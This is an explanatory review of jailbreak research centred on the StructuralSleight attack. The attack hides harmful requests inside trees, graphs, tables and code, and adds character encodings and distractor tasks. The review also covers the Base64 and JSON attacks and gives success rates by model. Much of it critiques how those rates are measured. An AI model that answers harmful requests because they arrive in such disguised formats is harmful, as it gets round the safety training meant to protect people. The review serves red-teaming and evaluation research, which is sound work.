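# StructuralSleight: jailbreaking language models with trees, tables and other text-encoded structures

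## Jailbreaks and why safety training can miss unusual formats

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for help with harmful acts such as building a weapon or committing fraud. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. People began posting jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media soon after OpenAI released it in 2022, and researchers have been collecting and classifying them since. In *StructuralSleight* (2024), Li, Xing and colleagues describe a jailbreak that places the harmful request inside a tree, a table or another structure written as text. Why this might work depends on what safety training does and what it leaves out.

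### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train language models in stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. It picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of toxic material. In a later stage, called alignment, human annotators rate or rank the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Safety training is the part of alignment that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

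Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe this reliance on human ratings as the main way of making models helpful and harmless, but a flawed one, since an answer that pleases an annotator isn't always a good answer. Developers therefore add adversarial training, in which they construct jailbreaks themselves and train the model to handle them properly. But they need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers move on to new jailbreaks as developers patch the old ones.

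Pretraining covers nearly every way people write things down, while safety training covers only the examples that somebody thought to include. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, argue that no set of preference examples could feasibly span everything in the pretraining text, and that the model's behaviour becomes unpredictable where the examples leave gaps. These gaps would not matter much if a model that had learned to refuse a request in one form always refused it in every other. Refusal does sometimes carry over to new forms, so the seriousness of the problem depends on how far it generalises.

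Most research on jailbreaks assumes that the attacker has black-box access, meaning they can type messages to the model and read its replies but cannot inspect its weights (the numbers set by training) or its training data. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version that allows only one message and one reply. The assumption matters for judging the risk because anyone with an account can attempt a black-box attack, with no equipment and little expertise.

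### Two ways for the training to fail

The standard explanation of why jailbreaks work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two failure modes. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) still starts from the same two.

Suppose a publisher trains an assistant to discuss detective novels but never reveal the culprit. A reader asks for a summary of every chapter. The assistant has learned both to follow instructions fully and to keep endings secret, and here it can't do both. If it gives away the ending, this is a case of competing objectives, in which its training to follow instructions has outweighed its training to refuse.

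Now suppose that all the publisher's examples of refusal were questions in English. A reader asks for the ending in Welsh. The assistant learned Welsh in pretraining, so it understands the question, and it names the murderer. It never learned to apply the secrecy rule to questions in Welsh, so it broke the rule even though nothing conflicted with it this time. This is mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to a kind of input that its safety training does not cover. Bengio and colleagues cite findings that real chatbots are more likely to act harmfully in languages that are scarce in their training data.

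Wei and colleagues supported their competing-objectives explanation with two comparisons. In one attack, they required the answer to open with an agreeable phrase, reasoning that a refusal rarely follows such an opening in ordinary text. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of their test requests, but only 6% when they replaced the phrase with a neutral greeting. In another attack, they set rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal and got harmful answers to 25% of requests. When they reversed the rules to invite an apology, they got none. The layout of the prompt stayed the same, so the differences evidently came from the content of the instructions.

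Mismatched generalization is harder to confirm because it is a claim about what safety training left out, and companies do not publish their safety training data. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. Later work on models that researchers can train themselves gives the idea more support. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* found that safety on unfamiliar attacks improved markedly when more answers were sampled for each attack and the best one was kept. This suggests that the model already had the relevant knowledge but refusal training did not reliably bring it out. The paper also found that this training leads models to rely on superficial shortcuts. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after safety tuning on a few kinds of unfinished prompt, a model became easier to jailbreak with most of the kinds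 that the tuning had left out. The proposed explanation is that the model had learned to spot surface patterns rather than what made the prompts harmful.

### The Base64 test

The best-known example of mismatched generalization is an encoding attack, a jailbreak that disguises the words of a request, for example with a cipher. Wei and colleagues used Base64, a common way to write data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. A sentence in Base64 looks like gibberish to a person, but large models had seen enough Base64 in pretraining to read it. The researchers thought safety training probably hadn't included such unusual requests.

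The researchers tested 30 jailbreak methods in April and May 2023 on Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. The main test set held 32 harmful requests. Half were the examples OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4's safety, and half came from Anthropic's own attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the companies had specifically worked on these requests. The researchers read every answer themselves and classified it as a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic of the request, or unclear, which meant that it missed the point or showed that the model had not understood. They did not grade the harmful answers for accuracy or usefulness.

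The table shows the share of the 32 requests that got a harmful, on-topic answer. Where the share of unclear answers was large, it is given in brackets. ROT13 is a simple letter-substitution cipher, and leetspeak replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols. JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data.

| Form of the test | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
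| Request in plain words | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Base64 request and Base64 answer | 34% | 38% | 3% (91% unclear) |
| Base64 request, ordinary answer | 9% | 0% | 0% (47% unclear) |
| ROT13 request | 16% (62% unclear) | 3% (91% unclear) | 6% (75% unclear) |
| Leetspeak request | 9% | 0% | 6% |
| Answer in JSON, as a style rule | 34% | 9% | 28% |
| JSON with worked examples | 53% | 0% | 6% |

These figures are for models that their makers replaced long ago. They are also coarse. Each request accounts for about three percentage points, so the gap between 34% for GPT-4 and 38% for Claude v1.3 is a single request.

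Still, the jump from almost nothing to more than a third is large, which helps explain why the Base64 result became the standard example of mismatched generalization. But those figures come from a version of the attack in which the model also had to reply in Base64. With only the request encoded, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 9% of requests and Claude v1.3 to none. If the attack worked only because safety training had never covered Base64 input, encoding the request should have been enough. Wei and colleagues inferred from the difference that whether a model refuses depends partly on the words it has already begun to produce. The agreeable-opening attack exploits the same property, so the Base64 result is not purely an example of mismatched generalization.

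### A disguise works only on a model that can read it

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three models, could not follow requests encoded in Base64. It gave harmful answers to just 3% of them, and 91% of its answers were unclear. It also failed a harmless control question in Base64, whose answer was "unicorn". Its low rate of harmful answers on this test is therefore not evidence that it was safe. When a popular role-play prompt of the time was used with the same requests in ordinary English, the model gave harmful answers to 97% of them.

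An encoding attack can therefore fail either because the model cannot read the request or because it reads the request and refuses it. The models mostly could not read ROT13, and even GPT-4 gave unclear answers to 62% of the requests written in it. Leetspeak is much easier to read. All three models answered the harmless question in Leetspeak but refused between 84% and 100% of the harmful requests, so their safety training covered that format, or nearly did. GPT-4 could read Base64 well enough to answer but did not reliably refuse harmful requests written in it.

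(The control was a rough instrument. Claude v1.3 got the harmless question wrong in the full Base64 test while giving harmful answers to 12 of the 32 requests, so it could clearly read some of what it was given.)

A more capable model can therefore be easier to attack in this way. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, unlike GPT-3.5 Turbo, and this skill made it vulnerable to Base64-encoded prompts. Maple and colleagues describe the pattern as a capability threshold that researchers have documented repeatedly. A model below the threshold responds harmlessly only because it misreads the prompt, but once a model can read the prompt, the attack succeeds unless safety training covers the disguised form.

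Developers have done a lot to extend that coverage since 2023. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching models the text of safety rules and training them to reason about those rules before answering, which should make their responses depend less on whether a request resembles a past example. Bengio and colleagues list requests in cipher among the known jailbreaks and add that many leading models now resist most of the listed methods. Progress is uneven, however. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that the cost of breaking a leading model varied more than a hundredfold between companies, and it still describes encoding as a way to put a request into a form that safety training may have covered less.

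### Unusual output formats

Besides disguised words, Wei and colleagues listed other things that models can do but that safety training may not have explored, such as answering in an unusual output format like JSON. A JSON file holds labelled fields inside brackets, with nothing secret or scrambled. A jailbreak doesn't need a cipher if the format alone can get a request past safety training.

They ran two tests with JSON. In the first, they told the model to answer only in JSON, and GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of requests, Claude v1.3 to 9% and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 28%. In the second, they gave the model worked examples in JSON to continue, and the rates were 53% for GPT-4, 0% for Claude v1.3 and 6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hardly any of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were unclear, so it could evidently handle both tests, and the reading problem that spoiled the Base64 comparison does not arise here.

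These two tests don't prove on their own that an unfamiliar format can get past safety training. In their appendix, Wei and colleagues describe the first as an attack through style rules and the second as a mixture of style rules and a planted opening, two techniques they had explained by competing objectives. They also tried a style rule that restricted only vocabulary and punctuation, with no data format. It drew harmful answers to 22% of requests from GPT-4, 25% from Claude v1.3 and 69% from GPT-3.5 Turbo. For two of the three models, this rule about ordinary prose worked better than a rule about JSON. JSON may have mattered because it was rare in safety training, or because any fussy instruction about style would have made the stock phrases of a refusal less likely, and the tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

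More recent evidence also suggests that a request's form matters, but it doesn't settle the question. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with eleven attacks drawn from published work and other known sources. Attacks that wrapped the request in a structured container, which they call wrappers and schemas, drew unsafe answers 32.8% of the time on average. Encoding tricks were in a group of categories with rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, not far above the 11.08% measured for the same requests with no attack. The automatic judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of the answers that human labellers considered safe, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap between the categories is still wide enough to be interesting. The researchers keep the individual attacks secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't tell whether the container or something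 else that came with it caused the higher rate.

None of these tests kept the wording of a request fixed and changed only its arrangement on the page, so they left open whether the arrangement itself matters. Li and colleagues noted the same gap in earlier work, which had concentrated on plain text and had not specifically explored the structure of the prompt.

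## Text-encoded structures and the attack built on them

Li and colleagues built a tool called StructuralSleight to test how much the arrangement of a prompt matters. It writes harmful requests into twelve kinds of structure, sends them to a model, and then tries again with other jailbreak methods added.

The researchers had some reason to expect structure to matter, because earlier studies had found that language models have trouble with structured text such as graphs and tables. Models also do worse on the "long tail" of their training data, the many kinds of text that each appear only rarely. In the researchers' motivating example, models refused a request when it was asked directly, encoded, or placed among other tasks, but answered it when it appeared inside a graph.

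### What counts as an uncommon text-encoded structure

Language models are trained mostly on ordinary prose, which is read in order from start to finish. Li and colleagues use the term "uncommon text-encoded structure", or UTES, for text that differs from prose in three ways. Its organisation is non-linear, so a reader has to follow links or levels to see how the parts relate. It uses notation from a technical field, such as brackets, tags or arrows. Its content is typed, meaning each entry has a label showing what kind of thing it is.

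StructuralSleight gives the harmless example of a cake recipe written as a tree. The cake sits at the top and the parts of the recipe branch off below it, so the text no longer reads from start to finish. Symbols show which entry belongs under which, and labels distinguish ingredients from steps. A cookbook would print the same recipe as a list and a few paragraphs.

The researchers chose twelve structures and sorted them into four groups, according to which of the three features stands out and what people use the structure for:

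- data structures: trees, graphs (points joined by links) and data dictionaries (named entries, each with its own details)
- logical structures: mind maps, flowcharts and sequence diagrams, which set out the order of events in a process
- tables: written in HTML (the language of web pages), LaTeX (a typesetting system popular with scientists) or Markdown (a simple way to format plain text)
- code and markup: Python classes (templates for objects in the Python programming language), JSON, and XML, which labels data with tags

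Programmers routinely use many of these formats. Although the name includes the word "uncommon", none of the three defining features concerns how often a structure appears in training data. The researchers assumed that the structures were rare.

The wording of that assumption changed slightly between versions of the paper. Li and colleagues posted it on arXiv on 13 June 2024 and revised it on 19 July 2024 and in February 2025. The abstract of the July version, titled *Exploiting Uncommon Text-Encoded Structures for Automated Jailbreaks in LLMs* (2024), describes structures "rarely used during LLM training". The 2025 version calls them "long-tailed" and renames them "uncommon text-organization structures", or UTOS. The number of structures and the headline result are the same in both.

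### Three stages of attack

The first stage is the structure-only attack (SA). The model receives a partly empty structure and an instruction to complete it. One of the filled parts contains the harmful request in plain words. By filling in the blanks, the model answers the request, even though it isn't phrased as a question.

Even this simplest version changes both the layout of the request and the model's task, which is now to complete a form. It is "structure-only" in the sense that the researchers have not yet disguised any words or added any other tasks.

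The combined attack (SCA) adds one of six other methods to the structure. Five are encoding attacks, which replace, rearrange or re-encode the characters of the request. The sixth is a context-level method that surrounds the request with a series of unrelated, harmless tasks. For this method, Li and colleagues drew on the idea of competing objectives and also hoped the other tasks would distract the model.

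The fully combined attack (FSA) uses a structure, an encoding and the surrounding tasks together.

Twelve structures and six added methods make 72 possible pairs, and testing them all on 520 requests would take 37,440 prompts per model. StructuralSleight instead uses a greedy strategy, in which each stage builds only on what worked best in the previous one. The first stage tests the structures alone and keeps the most successful one from each of the four groups, separately for each model. That leaves 24 pairs per model for the second stage. The third stage builds one full combination per model from the methods that did well earlier.

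On GPT-4o, for example, the structures selected were graphs (37.69%), Python classes (23.08%), mind maps (22.12%) and LaTeX tables (6.54%). Data dictionaries and trees both scored higher than the last three, but the rule excluded them for the sake of variety because they were in the same group as graphs.

A greedy search can also miss a structure that does badly alone but well with an encoding, because the tool tries that pairing only if the structure was the best in its group. The researchers also don't seem to have followed their own rule strictly. Their full combination for GPT-4 used a data dictionary, which had succeeded with only 0.19% of requests on that model, although graphs, from the same group, had succeeded with 4.62%.

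### The models and the requests

Li and colleagues tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Opus, and Meta's Llama 3 70B. The requests were 520 instructions to do something harmful, taken from AdvBench, a benchmark introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The instructions cover themes such as misinformation, discrimination and cybercrime. The 2023 paper gives the number of these instructions as 500.

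Models of that period mostly refused these instructions when asked directly. In the 2023 paper, GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of a sample of 388 instructions and GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1.8%, while the two Claude models tested refused them all. Li and colleagues used a smaller sample from AdvBench and report 0% compliance with direct requests for all six of their models.

For the structure-only stage, StructuralSleight encoded each of the 520 requests in each of the twelve structures, producing 6,240 prompts. It sent each prompt once to each of the six models, for 37,440 queries in total. A judge model then scored the answers, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of answers it judged harmful.

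These results are from 2024, and most of the models tested have since been withdrawn by their makers. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates of 21 July 2025 for Claude 2.0 and 5 January 2026 for Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, the only version of GPT-4o available when the paper first came out. OpenAI plans to shut down the later versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. The success rates don't show how often the same attack would work on current models.

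### Results for structure alone

The table shows the structure-only success rate, in per cent, for each structure and model. Structures and models are both sorted by average success rate, highest first.

| Structure | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 2.0 | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python class | 87.31 | 23.08 | 17.50 | 29.42 | 28.08 | 1.73 | 29.81 |
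| Graph | 90.38 | 37.69 | 13.85 | 5.19 | 4.62 | 0.96 | 24.89 |
| Tree | 84.62 | 28.85 | 12.31 | 5.96 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 23.32 |
| Data dictionary | 63.27 | 30.19 | 14.04 | 4.04 | 0.19 | 1.35 | 17.58 |
| Sequence diagram | 81.54 | 10.38 | 5.38 | 2.12 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 14.95 |
| Mind map | 62.31 | 22.12 | 9.42 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 14.48 |
| Flowchart | 69.04 | 14.04 | 7.88 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 13.63 |
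| Markdown table | 68.65 | 5.00 | 3.46 | 1.15 | 1.92 | 0.00 | 13.24 |
| LaTeX table | 67.50 | 6.54 | 1.35 | 3.65 | 3.46 | 0.19 | 12.64 |
| JSON | 59.62 | 5.38 | 1.35 | 1.73 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 11.21 |
| HTML table | 49.81 | 3.27 | 2.31 | 1.92 | 2.50 | 0.00 | 8.98 |
| XML | 21.35 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.24 |
| All twelve | 67.12 | 15.54 | 7.44 | 4.79 | 3.69 | 0.38 | 15.66 |

(The averages in the last column are the paper's own. They differ by up to 1.8 percentage points from the means of their rows, so that Python classes should stand at about 31.2% and graphs at 25.4%, but the ranking hardly changes.)

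GPT-3.5 Turbo was far more vulnerable than the other models. Structures drew harmful answers from it 67.12% of the time on average, and graphs did so for 470 of the 520 requests. Li and colleagues concluded that safety training built around ordinary language does not generalise well to structured text. That seems a fair reading for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the average was 15.54% on GPT-4o, 0.38% on Claude 3 Opus (24 harmful answers to 6,240 prompts), and about 6.4% across the five models other than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers acknowledged that structure alone had a low success rate overall, which they attributed to the harmful words still being visible to the model.

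This is nearly the reverse of what happened with Base64, where GPT-3.5 Turbo was hard to attack because it couldn't read the request. It could evidently read a graph or a flowchart well enough to fill one in, so only its weaker safety training protected it. Newer models generally resisted better. The exception was GPT-4o, which complied about four times as often as the older GPT-4. Li and colleagues suggested that GPT-4o's ability to understand and follow instructions had improved faster than its safety training. That would fit the Base64 pattern, but it is hard to tell from only two models whether they are right.

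Success also varied widely between structures. Python classes averaged 29.81% and graphs 24.89%, compared with 11.21% for JSON and 3.24% for XML. The four groups explain little of this variation, since the code and markup group contains both the most and the least successful structures. Data structures did well as a group on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, while tables generally did poorly.

GPT-3.5 Turbo also raises every average in the last column. Without it, Python classes average about 20%, graphs about 12%, and JSON less than 2%. Python classes produced more than half of the successful attacks on GPT-4 and on Llama 3 70B, and no other structure reached 5% on GPT-4. When Wei and colleagues tested JSON on GPT-4 in 2023, they got harmful answers to a third or more of the requests, but here its success rate was 0.77%. The two studies used different prompts about a year apart, so the gap has several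 possible explanations, but JSON alone clearly wasn't enough to get past the later GPT-4.

### Results with other methods added

The success rates rose steeply when Li and colleagues also disguised the request. The next table shows the best result for each model at each stage. The researchers did not test GPT-3.5 Turbo beyond the first stage because it could not handle complex encodings.

| Model | Best with structure alone | Best combined attack | Fully combined attack |
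|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.38% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 28.08% | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 37.69% | 94.62% | 91% |
| Claude 2.0 | 17.50% | 96% | 17.88% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.73% | 82.31% | 20.38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 29.42% | 92% | 45.96% |

(The paper's own summary gives 37.69% as GPT-4's best result with structure alone. That is the figure for GPT-4o, and the detailed results for GPT-4 go no higher than 28.08%.)

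The 94.62% success rate on GPT-4o in the paper's abstract therefore comes from combining a structure with an encoding. Structure alone never exceeded 37.69% on that model. The difference is larger for Claude 3 Opus, which almost completely resisted structure alone but gave harmful answers to four requests in five when an encoding was added. The 2025 version of the paper leads with different numbers, from a smaller sample of AdvBench, in which the best combined attack on GPT-4o succeeds 98% of the time.

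Each figure in the middle column is also the highest among 24 pairs. The average success rate across all 24 was much lower, at 60.99% on GPT-4o and between 26% and 33% on each of the other four models. That is still several times the average for structure alone, so the improvement doesn't come only from selecting the best pairs.

Results for a given disguise varied widely between models. The encoding that reached 94.62% did about as well on two of the other models, but with structures from the same group, its success rate on one model was 1.54%. Even models from the same company had different weak points. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that safety training has covered different things in different models. Alternatively, some models may have been better than others at reading a particular encoding, as in the Base64 tests.

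Surrounding the request with other tasks worked nearly as well as the best encoding on GPT-4o, where it reached 94.23%. The two Claude models refused most such requests. Li and colleagues say this is because the method leaves the harmful words visible and the Claude models were especially sensitive to them. Sometimes a Claude model started on the harmless tasks and stopped when it reached the harmful one.

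The fully combined attack did worse than the best of the other combined attacks on all five models, although Li and colleagues had expected it to do best because it used every technique at once. The drop was small on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but the success rate halved on Llama 3 70B and fell from 96% to 17.88% on Claude 2.0, hardly better than structure alone.

They thought the prompts had become too complicated. With all three layers, a model has to decode the request, keep track of a series of tasks and fill in a structure, and it may make mistakes before it produces anything harmful. Some of GPT-4's answers at this stage were ambiguous or made no sense, which supports the idea. Complexity may not fully explain the Claude models' results, though, because they had already refused most requests surrounded by other tasks, and the fully combined attack brought those tasks back.

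## What the reported success rates measure

An attack success rate is a count divided by a total. If J is 1 for an answer that the judge counts as harmful and 0 for any other answer, the rate over n requests is

ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

The judge counted 492 of GPT-4o's 520 answers to the best combined attack as harmful, which gives the 94.62% in the paper's abstract. Researchers choose the requests, the number of attempts at each one, the version of the attack to report and the standard for a harmful answer. These choices can change the rate by tens of percentage points for the same model.

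### Attempts, requests and the threshold

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier study that reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival. For each request, the study drew 392 answers with its own method and picked the most promising one, but drew only one answer with the rival, so the two rates measured different things. If a request has a 1% chance of working on each try, it has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 tries.

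Li and colleagues avoided this problem by sending each prompt once. Their choice of requests was also fairly sound. The models in the StructuralSleight tests refused the requests when asked directly, so easy questions probably didn't inflate the results. By contrast, Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a benchmark in which models answered 31% to 52% of the supposedly harmful requests with no jailbreak, partly because some of them, such as requests for tips on using dating apps, broke no reasonable rule.

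The threshold for success is more of a concern. The judge model scored each answer from 1 to 10, where 1 meant completely safe, 5 meant risky in some contexts and 10 meant a direct violation. Li and colleagues counted scores of 5 or more as successful jailbreaks. The scale doesn't measure whether an answer was correct, complete or useful, so a vague answer with some risky content could count as much as a detailed one.

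### How often the judge was wrong

Structured answers are hard to judge automatically. A model may repeat the harmful request as part of the structure but fill in nothing harmful, and the judge may still count a success. For example, if the model returns the cake recipe tree with "chocolate cake" at the top and "ask a baker" in every blank, a judge checking for cake recipes might accept it because of the label and layout.

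Li and colleagues noticed this and gave it as the main reason a general-purpose judging prompt did badly. They wrote a new prompt that told the judge to pick out the material the model had added and assess only that. To test it, they labelled 520 of GPT-4's answers by hand. The answers came from fully combined attacks with randomly chosen structures and encodings, so many were confusing. With the general-purpose prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with the human labels on 340 answers and GPT-4o on 408. With the new prompt, these totals rose to 414 and 455. The researchers chose GPT-4o with the new prompt, which agreed with the human labels 87.5% of the time.

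That still leaves 65 errors in 520 answers. The fully combined attack on GPT-4 had a measured success rate of 54%, or about 281 answers. If the judge made 65 errors there too, and all of them were harmless answers counted as harmful, the true rate would be 41.5%. If all 65 were harmful answers that the judge missed, it would be 66.5%. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out, so the true rate is probably nearer 54%, but Li and colleagues did not report how many errors of each kind the judge made.

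Errors can also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relationship as

expected measured rate = (hit rate × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

The hit rate is the share of harmful answers that the judge labels harmful, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmful. In one example, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured success rates could still be 60% for one model and 46% for the other if, for instance, the judge had a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30% on the first model, and rates of 76% and 16% on the second.

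StructuralSleight checked its judge only on GPT-4's answers, so the judge's accuracy on the other models is unknown. It may be less accurate on Claude 2.0, which had the highest reported success rate, 96%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

False alarms are less of a concern for the low success rates. With structure alone, the judge counted only 24 of Claude 3 Opus's 6,240 answers as harmful, while a 1% false-alarm rate would have produced about 62. The judge evidently rarely marked that model's refusals as harmful. Its false alarms are more likely to matter where a model tried to fill in the structure.

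### The best of 24 combinations

Each headline rate for the combined attack is the highest among 24 combinations, and Li and colleagues chose the best combination using the same 520 requests on which they reported its success. A cleaner test would have chosen the combination using some of the requests and measured its success on the rest.

Luck probably explains little of the best combination's success rate. With 520 requests, the standard error of a rate near 95% is about one percentage point, so a fresh set of similar requests would likely have given a similar figure. What the attacker knows in advance matters more. On GPT-4o, the best combination succeeded 94.62% of the time, compared with an average of about 61% across the shortlist. On Claude 3 Opus, the figures were 82.31% and about 32%. To reach the higher rate, an attacker would need to know already which combination suits the model,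 since picking from the shortlist at random would yield only the average rate, in expectation. Finding the best combination took 12,480 prompts per model at this stage alone.

(An attacker could also try all 24 on the same request until one worked. That would succeed at least as often as the best single combination, so the headline isn't an upper limit either.)

Li and colleagues also selected the structures at an earlier stage, reporting that the ones they chose had already jailbroken ChatGPT in preliminary tests. The averages across the twelve structures therefore don't describe structured text in general, and a random sample of unusual formats might have had lower success rates.

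### Comparisons with other attacks

Li and colleagues' figures for GPT-4 do not support their claim that StructuralSleight significantly outperformed earlier methods. The 2024 version of the paper compares it with three other jailbreaks: PAIR, in which one language model writes and revises prompts to attack another; MasterKey, which uses a model trained to write jailbreaks; and CodeAttack, which presents the request as code. CodeAttack's success rate on GPT-4 was 80%, against 60% for StructuralSleight. CodeAttack also did slightly better on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 94% against 90.38%, but StructuralSleight did better on Claude 2.0, with 96% against 84%.

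The same comparison has no figures for the other methods on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Llama 3 70B, so it provides no baseline for the headline success rate of 94.62%.

The 2025 version drops CodeAttack and includes TAP, another method in which a language model refines its attacks over many queries. This version lists TAP at 90% on GPT-4 and StructuralSleight at 56%, so StructuralSleight is not the strongest attack on that model in either version.

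These comparisons are rough because Li and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from other papers instead of running those attacks themselves. The methods also had different numbers of attempts, which the 2024 version lists as five for MasterKey, three for PAIR and one each for CodeAttack and StructuralSleight. If anything, this put StructuralSleight at a disadvantage against MasterKey and PAIR.

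In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show how much a success rate taken from another paper can vary. They used AI agents to turn jailbreak papers into working code and re-ran 30 attacks under conditions close to the originals. They list PAIR's published rate on GPT-4 as 62% and measured 64%, whereas Li and colleagues had used 54%. TAP's published rate on GPT-4o was 94%, and they measured 86%.

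Across all 30 attacks, the new rates were on average only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but individual results ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above. The average may also be slightly too favorable to the original papers, because the agents had another chance to improve the code when a re-run fell more than 10 points short, but not when one came out too high. Since Fang and colleagues copied each paper's definition of success where they could, agreement shows that the result can be repeated, but not that the definition was a good one.

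### Figures that do not match

Some of the StructuralSleight results also conflict with each other. The summary table mistakenly lists a 37.69% success rate for structure alone on GPT-4, which makes the benefit of adding an encoding look like about 22 percentage points instead of 32.

A more important mismatch is that the fully combined attack did not always use the methods that had worked best earlier. On GPT-4, it used neither the best earlier structure nor the best earlier encoding. Li and colleagues had named two encodings as that model's weak points, and the attack used a different one. On Claude 3 Opus, it used a table, as the best earlier pairing had, but with an encoding that had reached a 65.19% success rate at the earlier stage instead of the one that had reached 82.31%.

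The success rate on those two models may have fallen partly because the full combination used weaker components, not only because too many layers of disguise make an attack worse. The case against extra layers is more convincing for Llama 3 70B and Claude 2.0, where the full combination kept the most successful encoding and the rate still fell by half or more.

Li and colleagues also write that the full combination beat the surrounding-tasks method on all five models. On GPT-4o, however, the combination had a 91% success rate, while the surrounding tasks had reached 94.23% with a structure from the same group.

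### How much depends on the judge

Newer research suggests that the choice of judge can matter more than any of these discrepancies. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter standard, counting a jailbreak as successful only if the model understands the request and answers it completely. They put 60 harmful questions through 11 jailbreaks, sent the results to GPT-4o mini and discarded answers with stock refusal phrases. They then labelled 330 of the remaining answers by hand, and only 73 (22%) met the standard.

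Huang and colleagues tried several existing judges and their own system, JailMeter, on the same answers. JailMeter first extracts the parts of an answer that bear on the original question. The other judges in the table come from the CodeAttack paper and three jailbreak benchmarks. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall that Huang and colleagues report.

| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Share of answers counted as successes |
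|---|---|---|
| Human labels | n/a | 22% |
| JailMeter | 97.27% | 22% |
| StrongREJECT | 80.89% | 8% |
| HarmBench (prompted version) | 79.70% | 34% |
| CodeAttack's judge | 75.15% | 35% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29.09% | 92% |

So the same answers could produce a success rate of 8% or 92%. Of these judges, CodeAttack's is the most similar to StructuralSleight's, since both score how far an answer violates a set of rules. CodeAttack's judge counted about 50% more successes than the human labellers did. Li and colleagues adapted StructuralSleight's judge to structured answers and tested it, so their rates aren't necessarily too high by the same proportion.

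Accuracy alone can also mislead. A judge that labeled all 330 answers as failed jailbreaks would be right 78% of the time, and one judge that Huang and colleagues tested scored almost exactly that while finding none of the successful jailbreaks. The StructuralSleight judge's 87.5% accuracy is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues did not say how many of their 520 test answers were harmful.

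How best to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded remains unsettled. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on JailMeter's answers and on a second set of 400, using the same underlying language model wherever possible. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate on both sets. It agreed with the human labels on JailMeter's set 95.2% of the time, more often than JailMeter itself did in that test. StrongREJECT scored 93.0% on the same set, compared with 80.89% in Huang and colleagues' test, which used a different underlying model.

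The scoring procedure can also change how attacks rank. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested eight attacks on three models and reports average success rates of 68.3%, 26.8% and 20.0% under three scoring procedures. The attack that ranked first under one procedure, with 52.7%, scored 6.7% under another.

Another way to avoid relying on a judge's opinion is to use questions with known answers. Nikolić and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse questions in easily checked subjects such as mathematics and biology. According to Huang and colleagues, they then tested whether jailbroken models answered correctly. The "tax" is the loss in answer quality caused by the jailbreak. Huang and colleagues object that such questions may not resemble real harmful requests. The loss may be smaller for stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*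 (2026) covers 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers, and reaches the conclusion in its title. StructuralSleight's success rates don't measure this loss, because the judge scored harm and not correctness.

### Newer models

No independent re-test of StructuralSleight appears to have been published. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues included it among the attacks they re-ran, and Maple and colleagues do not disclose which attacks their benchmark contains.

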